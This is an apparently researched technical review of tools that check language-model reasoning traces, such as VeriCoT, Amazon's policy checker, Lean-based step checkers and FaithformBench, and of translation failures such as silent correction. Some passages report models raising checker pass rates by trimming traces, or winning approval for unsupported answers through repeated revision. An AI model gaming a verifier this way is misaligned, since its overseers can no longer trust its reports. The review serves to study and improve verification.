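These rates are high for single premises, but a whole trace is less likely to be fully supported. If a BioASQ trace needs four premises from the source and errors are independent, the chance that the source supports all four is 0.873⁴, or 58%. The ratings also come from a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the premises.

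#### Self-correction and fine-tuning

Feng and colleagues also showed the model VeriCoT's verdicts on its failed traces and had it revise them. Pass rates rose much more than accuracy:

| Test | Pass rate before → after | Task accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

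Adding the judge's ratings to the feedback made little difference. In the tax-law example, the model passed by deleting its remark about jurisdiction, which the argument did not need. Such edits make a trace easier to check without changing its answer. Some revisions may also have repaired faulty reasoning, but the pass rate does not show how many did.

The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, on traces from Claude. Training on accepted traces instead of randomly chosen ones raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ, a gain of about four questions, and from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter. The team then trained the model on pairs of traces to prefer the accepted one to the rejected one. Pass rates rose by about four points on both tests, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points on BioASQ and rose by 0.7 on ProofWriter. The final ProofWriter score of 51.8% is still poor, since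 every answer in that test set is either "true" or "false" and random guessing would get about half right.

### Repeated translation: Amazon's policy checker

VeriCoT relies on one translation of each step, while a commercial checker from Amazon Web Services compares several. The system, described by An, Bayless and colleagues in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, checks whether a chatbot's answers comply with a company's written policy.

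A language model first translates the policy into formal rules, which people can inspect and correct. When an answer arrives, three language models each translate it into premises and a conclusion. A solver then tests whether the translations agree in meaning. By default all three must agree, or the checker returns "translation ambiguous". If they agree, the checker approves the answer only if the solver finds that the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

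One of their examples concerns the admission fee to a park. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers that this isn't enough. The low-season fee is $37.50. A 40% senior discount reduces it to $22.50, and a $10 processing charge and 10% tax bring the total to $35.75. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits worth $1 each for $0.60, although anyone who uses them gets a discount of only 25%. The fee, including the processing charge, is then $38.125 before tax. The visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, which is within the budget. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's conclusion did not follow. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

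An and colleagues claim "soundness" above 99%, but they define the word in an unusual way:

soundness = 1 − (wrongly approved answers / all answers checked)

The test ran 563 items three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The checker wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them, which gives a score of 99.4%, but a checker that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure. The tested checker made 179 approvals in total, and the policy supported the answer in 169 of them, a precision of 94.4%. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers.

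Adding the second and third translations made the checker stricter but greatly reduced the share of valid answers it accepted. With a single translation, it wrongly approved 27 answers and accepted 28.0% of the valid ones. Without a solver, three language-model judges that all had to agree wrongly approved 30 answers and accepted 32.4% of the valid ones, with a precision of 92.4%. An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval can do real harm in a regulated industry, while an unapproved answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision.

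The test items may also be easier to judge than real mistakes. The team made the invalid ones mechanically from human answers, by removing conditions, negating claims or merging contradictory conditions, and acknowledges that these may not represent the errors models make. Their case study of an airline's refund policy is closer to actual use but has only 62 items. In that study, people spent several hours correcting the formal rules, which reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5%. The team used some of the test items while correcting the rules, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

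The strictness did help when a model repeatedly revised its answers to get approval. Fourteen questions in the larger test had no answer in the source text. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's checker had approved an answer to one of these questions, the three judges together had approved answers to nine, and a single language-model judge had approved answers to all fourteen.

### Step-by-step proofs in Lean

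*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a mathematical solution into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. In one example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the step replaces (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) with 4 × 6 × 1. The theorem states that the two expressions leave the same remainder when divided by 7. They do, because n + 2 leaves a remainder of 4, n + 4 leaves 6, and n + 6 leaves 1.

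Lean checks proofs but doesn't produce them by itself here, so a second language model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts at each one. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, its translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or no attempt succeeded. A step in the last state may still be true, because the translation may have turned it into a false theorem or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 theorems from model-written solutions. The rest failed because of incorrect steps, incorrect translations or missed proofs, in unknown proportions.

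Because single verdicts are so noisy, Liu and colleagues do not use them directly. They train a small neural network to predict from a solution's sequence of states whether its final answer is right, then combine that prediction with the score from a process reward model. To test the result, they had models write five solutions to each problem and used different methods to select one. On 500 competition problems (MATH-500), the share of right answers was:

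| Selection method | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution, no selection | 49.1% | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| Lean states only | 55.1% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Math-Shepherd's process reward model only | 58.1% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Math-Shepherd's model and a model that scores whole solutions | 59.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| Lean states and a process reward model (Safe) | 60.0% | 80.4% | 52.4% |
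| Perfect selection | 70.8% | 87.8% | 62.6% |

The Lean states clearly carry information, since they are the small network's only input about a solution. But they did worse than Math-Shepherd's model, even though that model was trained on noisy roll-out labels. The fairest comparison for Safe is with the combination of two learned models, because combining any two scores tends to help. Safe beat that combination by 0.4 points for Llama 3.1, 0.6 for GPT-4o and 2.3 for DeepSeekMath. It also needed roughly four to eight times as many language-model calls as a process reward model, which Liu and colleagues name as an obstacle to using Safe as a reward in reinforcement learning.

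Other Lean-based checkers face the same difficulty with translation and missed proofs. Before attempting a proof, *HERMES* (2025) translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and has a model compare it with the original step. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a checker on 137 human-written proofs and reports few false positives, but the checker marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

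### Solver feedback during generation and training

A checker that runs after the trace is finished cannot stop an early error from spoiling later steps. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, therefore trained models to call logic software while they reason. The model writes a step in ordinary language and then code that tests it. A program runs the code and adds the output to the trace before the model continues. The model can do this up to four times per problem.

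They were partly motivated by a measurement on ordinary traces. Formal checks disproved 39.3% of steps in traces with a right final answer and 52.4% in traces with a wrong one. It is hard to believe that 39.3% is the rate of reasoning errors. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 92% of five-step traces with a right answer would contain at least one, far above the rates ProcessBench's expert annotators found even on Olympiad-level problems. The models and problems differed, but mistranslation probably accounts for many of the disproved steps.

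Training had two stages. In the first, the team had a stronger model add formal checks to worked solutions, ran the code, and kept only the checks whose output matched the expected result or differed trivially. In the second, they used GRPO to reward a right final answer, a tidy format and not too many calls to the software. The reward formula contains no term for the solver's verdict on a step, although the paper describes its approach as penalising errors in intermediate steps. A trace in which the solver disproved a step can therefore earn the full reward if the answer is right. The verdicts influence training only indirectly, by helping the model to reach the right answer. By contrast, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) includes the solver's verdicts in the reward, which favours steps that add something new and agree with the final solution.

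The 7-billion-parameter model of Cao and colleagues averaged 51.9% on six tests of logic, mathematics and science, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same data without formal checks. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the checks, because the model trained without them did worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard release of the same base model, which scored 43.7%. SimpleTIR, which runs Python code mainly to calculate, averaged 49.4%. It scored 41.0% on hard competition problems (AIME 2024), compared with 20.8% for the model with formal checks, but only 37.0% on logic puzzles (KOR-Bench), where the model with formal checks scored 51.0%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the ability to run code, with logic software adding most on problems that depend on deduction.

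An early version of the method required a formal check of every step in the argument, which hurt performance in mathematics. The model would guess a sum and have the solver confirm it, when computing the sum would have been easier. The team then let the model calculate directly and use logical checks only where they helped. This improved its performance in mathematics and preserved its performance in logic.

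*LogicTrack* (2026) still checks every step, but does so outside the model. A separate program translates each candidate step and tests it for entailment, a language model judges whether the stated explanations have a basis, and a search procedure uses both results to decide which steps to continue from.

Ganguly and colleagues trained the model to write and repair the formulas itself. They kept traces that reached the right answer and contained at least one meaningful solver check, and trained models to prefer these to traces with weak or failed checks. On 37 sets of questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. Some of this gain may come from selecting traces with right answers rather than from the solver. The largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, had little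 room to improve and rose from 99.1% to 99.5%.

### Choosing between a solver and a proof assistant

The main advantage of a solver is that it can check a formula without anyone having to write a proof. When a step does not follow, the solver can produce a counterexample, such as the park visitor who buys credits. A model can use that counterexample to revise its argument.

A solver is most reliable on a limited range of statements, such as comparisons of sums and choices among a few options. Statements that begin "for every", like the rule about ages, can make it search forever, so developers set a time limit. Amazon's checker leaves such statements out of its formulas. This works for policies because the rules can refer to a single customer.

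Lean can express far more mathematics than a solver like Z3. For example, a solver can immediately confirm that the first 10 odd numbers add up to 10², but proving that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² requires induction, which involves showing that if the claim holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Z3 does not normally find such proofs by itself. Lean can check one, but a person or a model has to write it first. Lean's check of a finished proof is also easier to trust, because it depends on a small core program, the kernel, whereas a solver's search involves much more code.

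The two tools differ most in what a failure means:

| Outcome | What it shows about the formula |
|---|---|
| Solver finds no counterexample after a complete search | The conclusion follows |
| Solver finds a counterexample | The conclusion does not follow |
| Solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time | Nothing |
| Lean accepts a proof | The conclusion follows |
| Lean accepts a proof of the theorem's negation | The conclusion does not follow |
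| The prover finds no proof | Nothing |

A developer who treats "no proof found" as "wrong" will penalise correct steps that are hard to prove. The number of these steps depends on how good the prover is and how many attempts it gets. A "not found" verdict from a knowledge base has the same problem. One remedy is to try to prove the step's negation too, and leave the step unlabelled if both attempts fail.

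For everyday deduction, a solver helps more when the argument is longer. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared models that reasoned in ordinary language with models that translated the problem and left the deduction to a solver. On standard tests with up to five steps, the solver usually improved strong models by less than one percentage point. On artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, models with a solver kept 76.7% of their accuracy, and models without one kept 62.2%. Small models often failed by writing formulas the solver could not read. Larger models mostly wrote readable formulas, and their remaining errors came mainly from formulas that misstated the text.

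## When the formal statement differs from the original step

A result from Lean or a solver applies to a step in the trace only if the formal statement means the same thing as the step, and neither program can check whether it does. Researchers call a translation faithful if it keeps the original meaning. A faithful translation of a false step is therefore also false, and a checker needs such translations to find errors.

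Many tests of translators use only correct mathematics, so they can't show what a translator does with an error. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested eight translators on both valid and invalid steps. They distinguish three failures, apart from producing no usable output at all. Here is each one for a step about three real numbers:

| Failure | Step in the trace | Formal statement |
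|---|---|---|
| Error induction | "a > b and b > c, so a > c" (valid) | If a > b, then a > c (false) |
| Silent correction | "a > b and b > c, so c > a" (invalid) | If a > b and b > c, then a > c (true) |
| Semantic drift | "a > b and b > c, so a > c" (valid) | If a > b, then b < a (true, but a different claim) |

Silent correction can be hard to spot. One false step in the benchmark starts from a real number x with 3^x = 5 and concludes that 3^(x+2) = 51. The right value is 5 × 3² = 45. Kimina, a language model fine-tuned to translate mathematics into Lean, declared x as a natural number instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the formal statement is vacuously true, and a prover proved it. When Kimina translated the original, correct step, which has 45 in place of 51, it declared x as a real number.

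Other translators made false steps provable in different ways:

| Translator | False step | Formal statement | Why Lean accepts a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator replaced the wrong value |
| GPT-5.2 | A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | The statement no longer mentions the segment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, with itself as a premise | The statement assumes what it should prove |
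| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, for natural numbers n | Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so both sides are 0 |
| Kimina | 1000 − 2 = 686 | The same equation, with contradictory premises | Anything follows from a contradiction |

A solver that first tests whether the premises can all be true together would catch both of Kimina's statements. It would miss the other four, because their premises are consistent.

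### How FaithformBench detects bad translations

The benchmark needs no human-written Lean translations. Cornish and colleagues built and ran it as follows:

1. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that ProcessBench's experts had found free of errors, and attached to each step the earlier steps it depends on.
2. GPT-5.2 rewrote each step to make it false but plausible, for instance by changing a sign or a bound.
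3. Each translator turned both versions into Lean statements.
4. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each statement and its negation.

If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of a false step, the translator has silently corrected the step. If the prover can neither prove nor refute a translation, the result counts as inconclusive, not as a failure.

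The method works only if the rewritten steps are false. Three language models classified 97.8% of them as false, and leaving out the doubtful ones changed no result by more than 0.01. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's classifications on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

The team combined the failures into a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations:

lower bound = ½ × false negative rate + ½ × false positive rate + failure rate

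The false negative rate is the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refutes. The false positive rate is the share of false steps whose translation it proves. The failure rate is the share of all steps for which the translator produces no usable Lean code. The first two rates are halved because half of the test steps are valid and half are false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a translator receives 1,000 valid steps and 1,000 false ones. It produces no usable Lean for 140 of the 2,000 (7%). The prover refutes the translations of 50 valid steps (5%) and proves the translations of 240 false steps (24%). As a share of all 2,000 steps, the bound is 2.5% + 12% + 7% = 21.5%, so at least 430 translations are unfaithful.

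The true share may be higher, because inconclusive results and semantic drift are not counted. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score, even though its translations would preserve none of the original steps' content.

A low bound also doesn't guarantee that a translator is good for finding errors. Suppose a second invented translator has a false negative rate of 15%, a false positive rate of 10% and a failure rate of 20%. Its bound is 32.5%, worse than the first translator's 21.5%. But it turns 10% of false steps into provable statements, compared with 24% for the first. Someone who wants to catch errors might reasonably prefer the second, even though it leaves more steps unchecked.

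### Results for eight translators

Four of the translators were models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task: Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald. The other four were much larger general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus.

All four fine-tuned translators silently corrected many false steps. Goedel handled valid steps best. The prover refuted the fewest of its translations, and Goedel was the only translator that failed to produce usable Lean for less than 10% of steps on the three harder problem sets. It also silently corrected the most false steps, particularly on those sets. It still ranked first of the four on the combined bound because it did so much better on the other two rates. StepFun came second, with Kimina and Herald well behind.

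Part of this pattern comes from how the false positive rate is calculated. The rate is a share of all false steps, including those for which the translator produced nothing and so couldn't silently correct the error. Herald failed most often, so it had fewer chances than Goedel to correct a false step. Calculating the rate only over false steps with usable translations would show how much of the difference between them remains.

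The general-purpose models' results suggest that a translator can preserve both valid and invalid steps. All four silently corrected errors less often than the fine-tuned models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better combined scores than Goedel on every problem set, mainly because they silently corrected fewer errors. However, their prompt told them not to correct mistakes and gave examples of false statements to copy, such as 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365. The prompt and the models' size could both have helped, so the comparison does not prove that fine-tuning causes silent correction. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a likely side effect of fine-tuning, since developers train these translators towards correct Lean proofs. They suggest including false statements in the training data so that models learn to leave errors in place.

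They also repeated the test of the fine-tuned models with cruder errors, which a simple program made by changing numbers or swapping operators. On the three harder sets, the share of false steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The team attributes the rise to crude errors being easier for a strong model to spot and repair. The program also sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which would raise the share too. These true steps probably don't explain the whole rise, because the other three translators' shares rose by at most 5 points.

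### Why silent correction is the worst failure for a checker

Error induction makes a checker reject a sound step. That wastes a training label, but the rejection gives people a reason to look, and the refutation often shows them what went wrong. In one case, Herald translated an identity about the three roots of a cubic equation into a statement about any three complex numbers whose product is 1. The prover refuted this statement with 1, −1 and −1, which are not the roots of that equation, so a reader can see that the translation left out the condition that the numbers be its roots.

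Silent correction gives a false step an accepted Lean proof. The proof is correct, so rechecking it does not reveal the error, and a developer has no particular reason to inspect a step that passed. Silent correction affects only false steps, which are the ones the checker is supposed to find.

A checker can have high precision and still miss many errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 steps are false, and that the checker accepts 80 of the 90 sound steps and, because of silent correction, 3 of the false ones. Its precision is 80/83, or 96%, but it misses 30% of the errors.

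Retrying the translation can make this worse. If a translator has a 10% chance of repairing a given false step, and a developer retries until Lean accepts a proof, the step has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing within five independent attempts. Amazon's policy checker avoids this by requiring several translations to agree, but translators that all tend to repair errors may agree on the repaired version.

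### True statements about something else

A translation can also be true and provable but say much less than the original. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. They give three versions in Lean, all of which compile:

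| Version | Claim about a continuous function f on a compact set K | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | If K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True and faithful |
| B | Some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | False when K is empty |
| C | If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x) | True but trivial |

Version A requires a single x that works for every y. Version C allows a different x for each y, so x can be y. That makes C true of any function on any set, even one with no maximum, such as f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. A prover can prove both A and C, so a successful proof does not show which one the translator wrote.

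Version B is the most literal translation, since the English sentence leaves out the condition that K is nonempty. Mathematicians take this condition for granted, so a faithful translator has to add it, and a rule against adding anything would reject a lot of ordinary mathematics. But a translator that adds whatever makes a claim true would be useless for checking, because it would hide the error when a model's trace omits a condition its argument needs. Which conditions the translator should add depends on what readers of the trace would take for granted.

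In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of the statements a leading translator produced for graduate-level analysis had drifted from the original. They count any change of meaning as drift, including changes like version B that make a true theorem false, so the figure covers more than semantic drift as Cornish and colleagues use the term. In 94% of the cases that annotators labelled, the translator had swapped "for every" and "there is", omitted a premise, changed the strength of the conclusion, or changed the type of an object, for example from real to rational numbers.

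### One symbol for two meanings

Translation into symbols can also hide an equivocation, an argument that uses one word in two senses. Take this trace:

1. Feathers are light.
2. Nothing light is dark.
3. So no feather is dark.

"Light" refers to weight in step 1 and to colour in step 2, so the conclusion does not follow. A crow's feather, for example, is light in weight but dark in colour. But if the translator writes Light(x) in both places, the solver receives a valid argument: all feathers are Light, nothing Light is Dark, so no feather is Dark. With separate symbols for weight and colour, the solver would find the counterexample.

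Checkers such as VeriCoT must reuse symbols from earlier steps so that the solver can connect one step to the next. Each reuse assumes that the word has kept its meaning. If it hasn't, one symbol stands for two meanings. The opposite mistake, using two symbols for one meaning, makes a sound argument fail. FaithformBench provides little evidence about either mistake because its perturbations mostly change values, formulas and operators.

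### Comparing formal statements by their logic

One remedy is to check what follows from the translation. In Mohammad and Sheikh's method, a language model proposes statements that should or should not follow from the original theorem, and Lean checks whether they follow from the translation. In tests, the method flagged 89.6% of altered translations and wrongly flagged 3% of faithful ones. A language model used as a judge flagged 63.3% of the altered translations at the same false alarm rate. The method did worst on changes of type, like the one Kimina made to x, flagging only 66% of them. These results need confirmation because they come from a workshop paper with some inconsistent figures (the counts for its test set add up to 2,132, not the stated 2,183).

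The method also has a problem in principle. Mohammad and Sheikh treat two statements as equivalent if Lean can use its library to prove that each implies the other. But versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are both true, so Lean can prove each one separately, and each then trivially implies the other. By this definition, C is a faithful translation, and a perfect prover would give A and C identical results. In practice, the method may still flag C because the prover has only 30 seconds per test and can miss the separate proofs.

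Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *SemantEq*. They point out that Lean can prove "5 is prime" equivalent to "the square root of 2 is irrational" simply because it can prove both. They compare a translation with a trusted formal version and accept the pair only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each statement to the other. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement with an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement. A program then checks whether the finished proof actually used one statement to reach the other.

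On 1,303 pairs of statements, the automatic search accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs (65.6%) and none of the non-equivalent pairs. The 65.6% depends partly on the team's relabelling. They changed 102 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they had reviewed 88 of these because their programs failed to accept them, though a person made each final decision. With the original labels, the search accepted 51.4% of the equivalent pairs and still accepted no non-equivalent ones.

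Inspecting the proofs matters more when a language model writes them. GPT-5.6 Sol, given prompts that left it free to use shortcuts, produced proofs in both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and Lean accepted them. The inspection program rejected all of these pairs. With the best prompt, the program accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs.

The main obstacle to using this method on reasoning traces is that it needs a trusted formal version, and nobody has one for a step a model has just written. Even published versions can be wrong. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 Lean translations in the ProofNet benchmark, rated 204 (56%) as unfaithful, including 104 that are mathematically false. A translation that repeats an error in its reference will pass the comparison. A developer could compare two independent translations instead, but they will match if both use one symbol for two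 meanings of "light".

### Comparing the formal statement with the text

The alternative is to compare the Lean statement directly with the original words, which currently requires a language model. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had models link each phrase of a text to the corresponding piece of Lean and mark each link as faithful or unfaithful. Their benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 items with 4,982 expert-annotated links. It includes a linear algebra textbook theorem that applies to vector spaces over the real or the complex numbers, but whose Lean version covered only the complex numbers. A reader who saw only the theorem could not detect this, because the book explains much earlier that its symbol **F** stands for either.

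GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested. It judged whether a translation was faithful with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. It missed most defects because it never linked the relevant phrases. Accuracy matters more for a checker that only accepts or rejects, since one defect is enough to reject a translation. Finding every defect matters for repair, since a developer who fixes the reported defect will often leave another in place.

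Models also did poorly at recognising missing context. The team removed the surrounding text from 85 items so that nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful. Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable and gave a definite verdict on the rest. When the team supplied the context, Astra judged both possible readings correctly in 96.9% of cases. A checker that sees one step at a time may therefore guess, so it should also receive the problem and the earlier definitions.

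Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, apply a semantic check to the steps of a proof. They start from a problem that a faithful translation does not solve. If a trace argues from a to b and then from b to c, a prover may find its own way from a to c, and its proof says nothing about either of the two steps. FaithSieve therefore breaks the proof into small transitions, selects suspicious ones, and writes out what each has to establish. A language model then scores how well the Lean statement matches:

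faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

Each score lies between 0 and 1. The premise and conclusion scores are averages over the individual conditions and claims, and the overall score covers broader faults such as a reversed implication or a vacuous statement. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a scorer gives Kimina's version of the 3^x = 5 step 0 for the type of x and 1 for the equation, so the premise score is 0.5. If the conclusion scores 1 and the vacuous condition lowers the overall score to 0.4, the final score is √0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.28. When a score is too low, the system revises the Lean statement and scores it again, to avoid relying on a proof of the wrong claim.

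With GPT-5.4 as its language model, FaithSieve located the first error, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve scored 84.5% and GPT-5.4 alone scored 75.0%. These gains come from the whole system, including the division into smaller steps, so they do not measure Lean's separate contribution.

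FaithSieve can still miss a silent correction made before the Lean translation. A language model first rewrites the proof into smaller steps and is instructed not to change any claim. If it repairs a false claim anyway, the scorer may compare the Lean conclusion with the repaired claim instead of the original and score it as a perfect match.

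## Reasoning errors that pass every check

A checker with a complete knowledge base and a perfect translator would have no missing entries and no silent corrections, but it would still accept some bad arguments. Look-up tests only whether a claim is true, and entailment tests only whether a conclusion follows from a particular set of premises. People expect more from an argument than that. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for judging traces, sort the criteria into four groups:

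- **Groundedness:** the step agrees with the question and any documents that came with it.
- **Validity:** the step contains no error of inference or calculation.
- **Coherence:** earlier steps supply what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing explains where the 42 came from.
- **Utility:** the step helps to reach the right answer.

A judge that does well on one criterion can do badly on another. Lee and Hockenmaier collected results in which scores for groundedness and validity correlated only weakly. A small model trained to recognise entailment between sentences did well on groundedness but trailed language-model judges by more than 10 points on validity. None of the four criteria directly measures whether the written argument produced the answer.

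### An exception that nobody translated

The benefits case from VeriCoT shows how a true rule can lead to a wrong conclusion. The checker has the document's rule and two facts about Charlie:

- for every person x, if age(x) < 21 and livesWithParent(x), then eligible(x)
- age(Charlie) ≤ 18
- livesWithParent(Charlie)

The step to check is eligible(Charlie), and the solver reports that it follows. Suppose a later clause excludes married children, and Charlie is married. If nobody translates that clause for the solver, the verdict doesn't change. Charlie does not qualify, even though every premise is in the document and every step follows.

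VeriCoT would not look for the clause, because the step already passes the entailment test.

Adding the clause later does not withdraw the conclusion either, because in classical logic an added premise never removes a conclusion. A new premise can rule out some of the cases in which the old premises are all true, but it cannot add any, so the conclusion still holds in those that remain. Suppose the checker adds "for every person x, if married(x), then not eligible(x)" and married(Charlie). The solver can now derive both that Charlie is eligible and that he is not. A checker that tests its premises for consistency will report a conflict, but the formulas do not specify that the exclusion overrides the general rule. VeriCoT might even discard the clause, since it drops new premises that contradict what it has already established.

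One remedy is to write the exception into the rule: if age(x) < 21 and livesWithParent(x) and not married(x), then eligible(x). Charlie's eligibility then no longer follows. But the eligibility of Dana, who is 17, doesn't follow either, because Dana's file doesn't mention marriage. The checker needs a premise to rule out each exception, so a rule with twelve exceptions needs twelve extra facts about every applicant.

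The alternative is a default logic, which allows the inference that someone is eligible unless there is information to the contrary. Dana qualifies until someone adds that she is married. This is closer to how people read regulations, but it takes more computation because each new fact can overturn earlier conclusions. If two defaults support opposite conclusions, someone also has to rank them.

Neither remedy works if the clause never reaches the checker. Catching that omission takes a coverage check, which goes through the document and requires either a formula for each clause or a recorded reason for leaving it out. The work increases with the length of the document and the number of cross-references, and whoever decides that a clause is irrelevant can be wrong. Omitted evidence is even harder to catch. For example, a doctor's conclusion that a chest pain is muscular may follow from everything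 in the notes, but a list of clauses would not reveal an abnormal heart trace in another department's file.

### A bridging premise that is too strong

The step "This patient's risk is not high, so it is low" follows with the premise "whatever is not high is low", but that premise is false because a risk can be moderate. The solver cannot detect this error because it takes its premises as true. In the extreme case, the premise "if the earlier statements are true, so is the conclusion" would make any conclusion follow. A knowledge base rarely helps catch such premises, since most entries describe particular things rather than general rules.

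Such a premise is easy to write by accident. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model could supply background knowledge such as "low" equals "not high". This equivalence is false because, although a low risk is never high, a risk that is not high may be moderate.

A developer could have a second model look for counterexamples to each bridging premise without showing it the step that the premise is meant to support. This hides from that model which answer would let the trace pass. The check would require at least one more model call per premise, and experts would have to settle disputed cases. It would also reject many useful rules of thumb, because most common-sense generalisations have exceptions. VeriCoT's judge, which rated 84% to 93% of common-sense premises acceptable, applied a less demanding test.

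### Premises that cannot all be true

Suppose a trace relies on three statements: Ana arrived before Ben, Ben arrived before Carl, and Carl arrived before Ana. Any two can be true together, but all three cannot. The trace uses the first two to infer that Ana arrived before Carl, and later uses the last two to infer that Ben arrived before Ana. A checker that gives the solver only the premises each step uses will accept both inferences, and comparing the premises in pairs will not reveal the conflict.

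The solver can find a contradiction among the premises with one more call that tests them all together. The call usually takes little compute, but its result is harder to use because it shows that at least one premise is false without showing which. Good traces also contain statements that conflict on purpose. A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of its conclusion, and a model may try x = 3, find that it fails, and move on to x = 4. The checker therefore has to record where each assumption starts and ends. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics were not designed for long traces that contain hesitation and backtracking.

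Some evidence suggests that checking steps one at a time can miss contradictions between them. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model trained only on process rewards often wrote steps that looked plausible alone but contradicted each other. A language model did the error analysis, and the trained model had only 0.5 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### True steps that do not answer the question

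In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was asked whether the statement "Fiona is not big" was true, but it produced an argument that Anne is big. Every step was true, and the final answer happened to be right. Both look-up and an entailment test would accept each step, because neither compares the steps with the question.

Zheng and colleagues built a system called MATP that can catch this error in deductive problems, where the premises settle whether a statement is true or false. It works as follows:

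1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the steps and the statement in question into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is".
2. Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, tries to prove each step and its negation from the premises. The step is then marked true, false or unknown.
3. MATP collects the true steps, leaving out any that add nothing new, and tests whether they are enough to settle the question.
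4. It assigns the trace to one of six classes.

| Final answer | Are all steps true? | Do the true steps settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes |
| Right | No | Yes |
| Right | Yes | No (the trace about Anne) |
| Right | No | No |
| Wrong | Yes | Not used |
| Wrong | No | Not used |

The study covered 10,830 traces from ten models. To test MATP's step labels, three of the researchers labelled the steps of 600 traces by hand. MATP's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three labels, was 94.3% and 91.2% on two sets of artificial puzzles and 84.4% on FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural language. GPT-4o scored between 45% and 49% when it judged the steps directly. However, the 600 traces were all ones whose translation Vampire could run. Across the whole study, MATP failed to analyse about 1% of traces on the artificial sets and 31.9% on FOLIO.

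In a test with flaws the team had planted, MATP also correctly classified 198 of 200 puzzle solutions, some original and some altered, at about nine seconds per task. Its main practical limitation is that it needs the right answer in advance. When the prover's result differs from the answer key, MATP treats the translation as faulty and tries again, up to three times in all.

MATP assumes that the premises are true and complete, so it would put Charlie's trace in the best class. If the premises contradict each other, it returns an error message instead of a classification. It marks unsupported bridging claims as unknown, but the team proposes having a model supply common knowledge as extra premises, which would weaken this protection. The best class can also include traces that skip inferences or contain true steps that the proof doesn't use.

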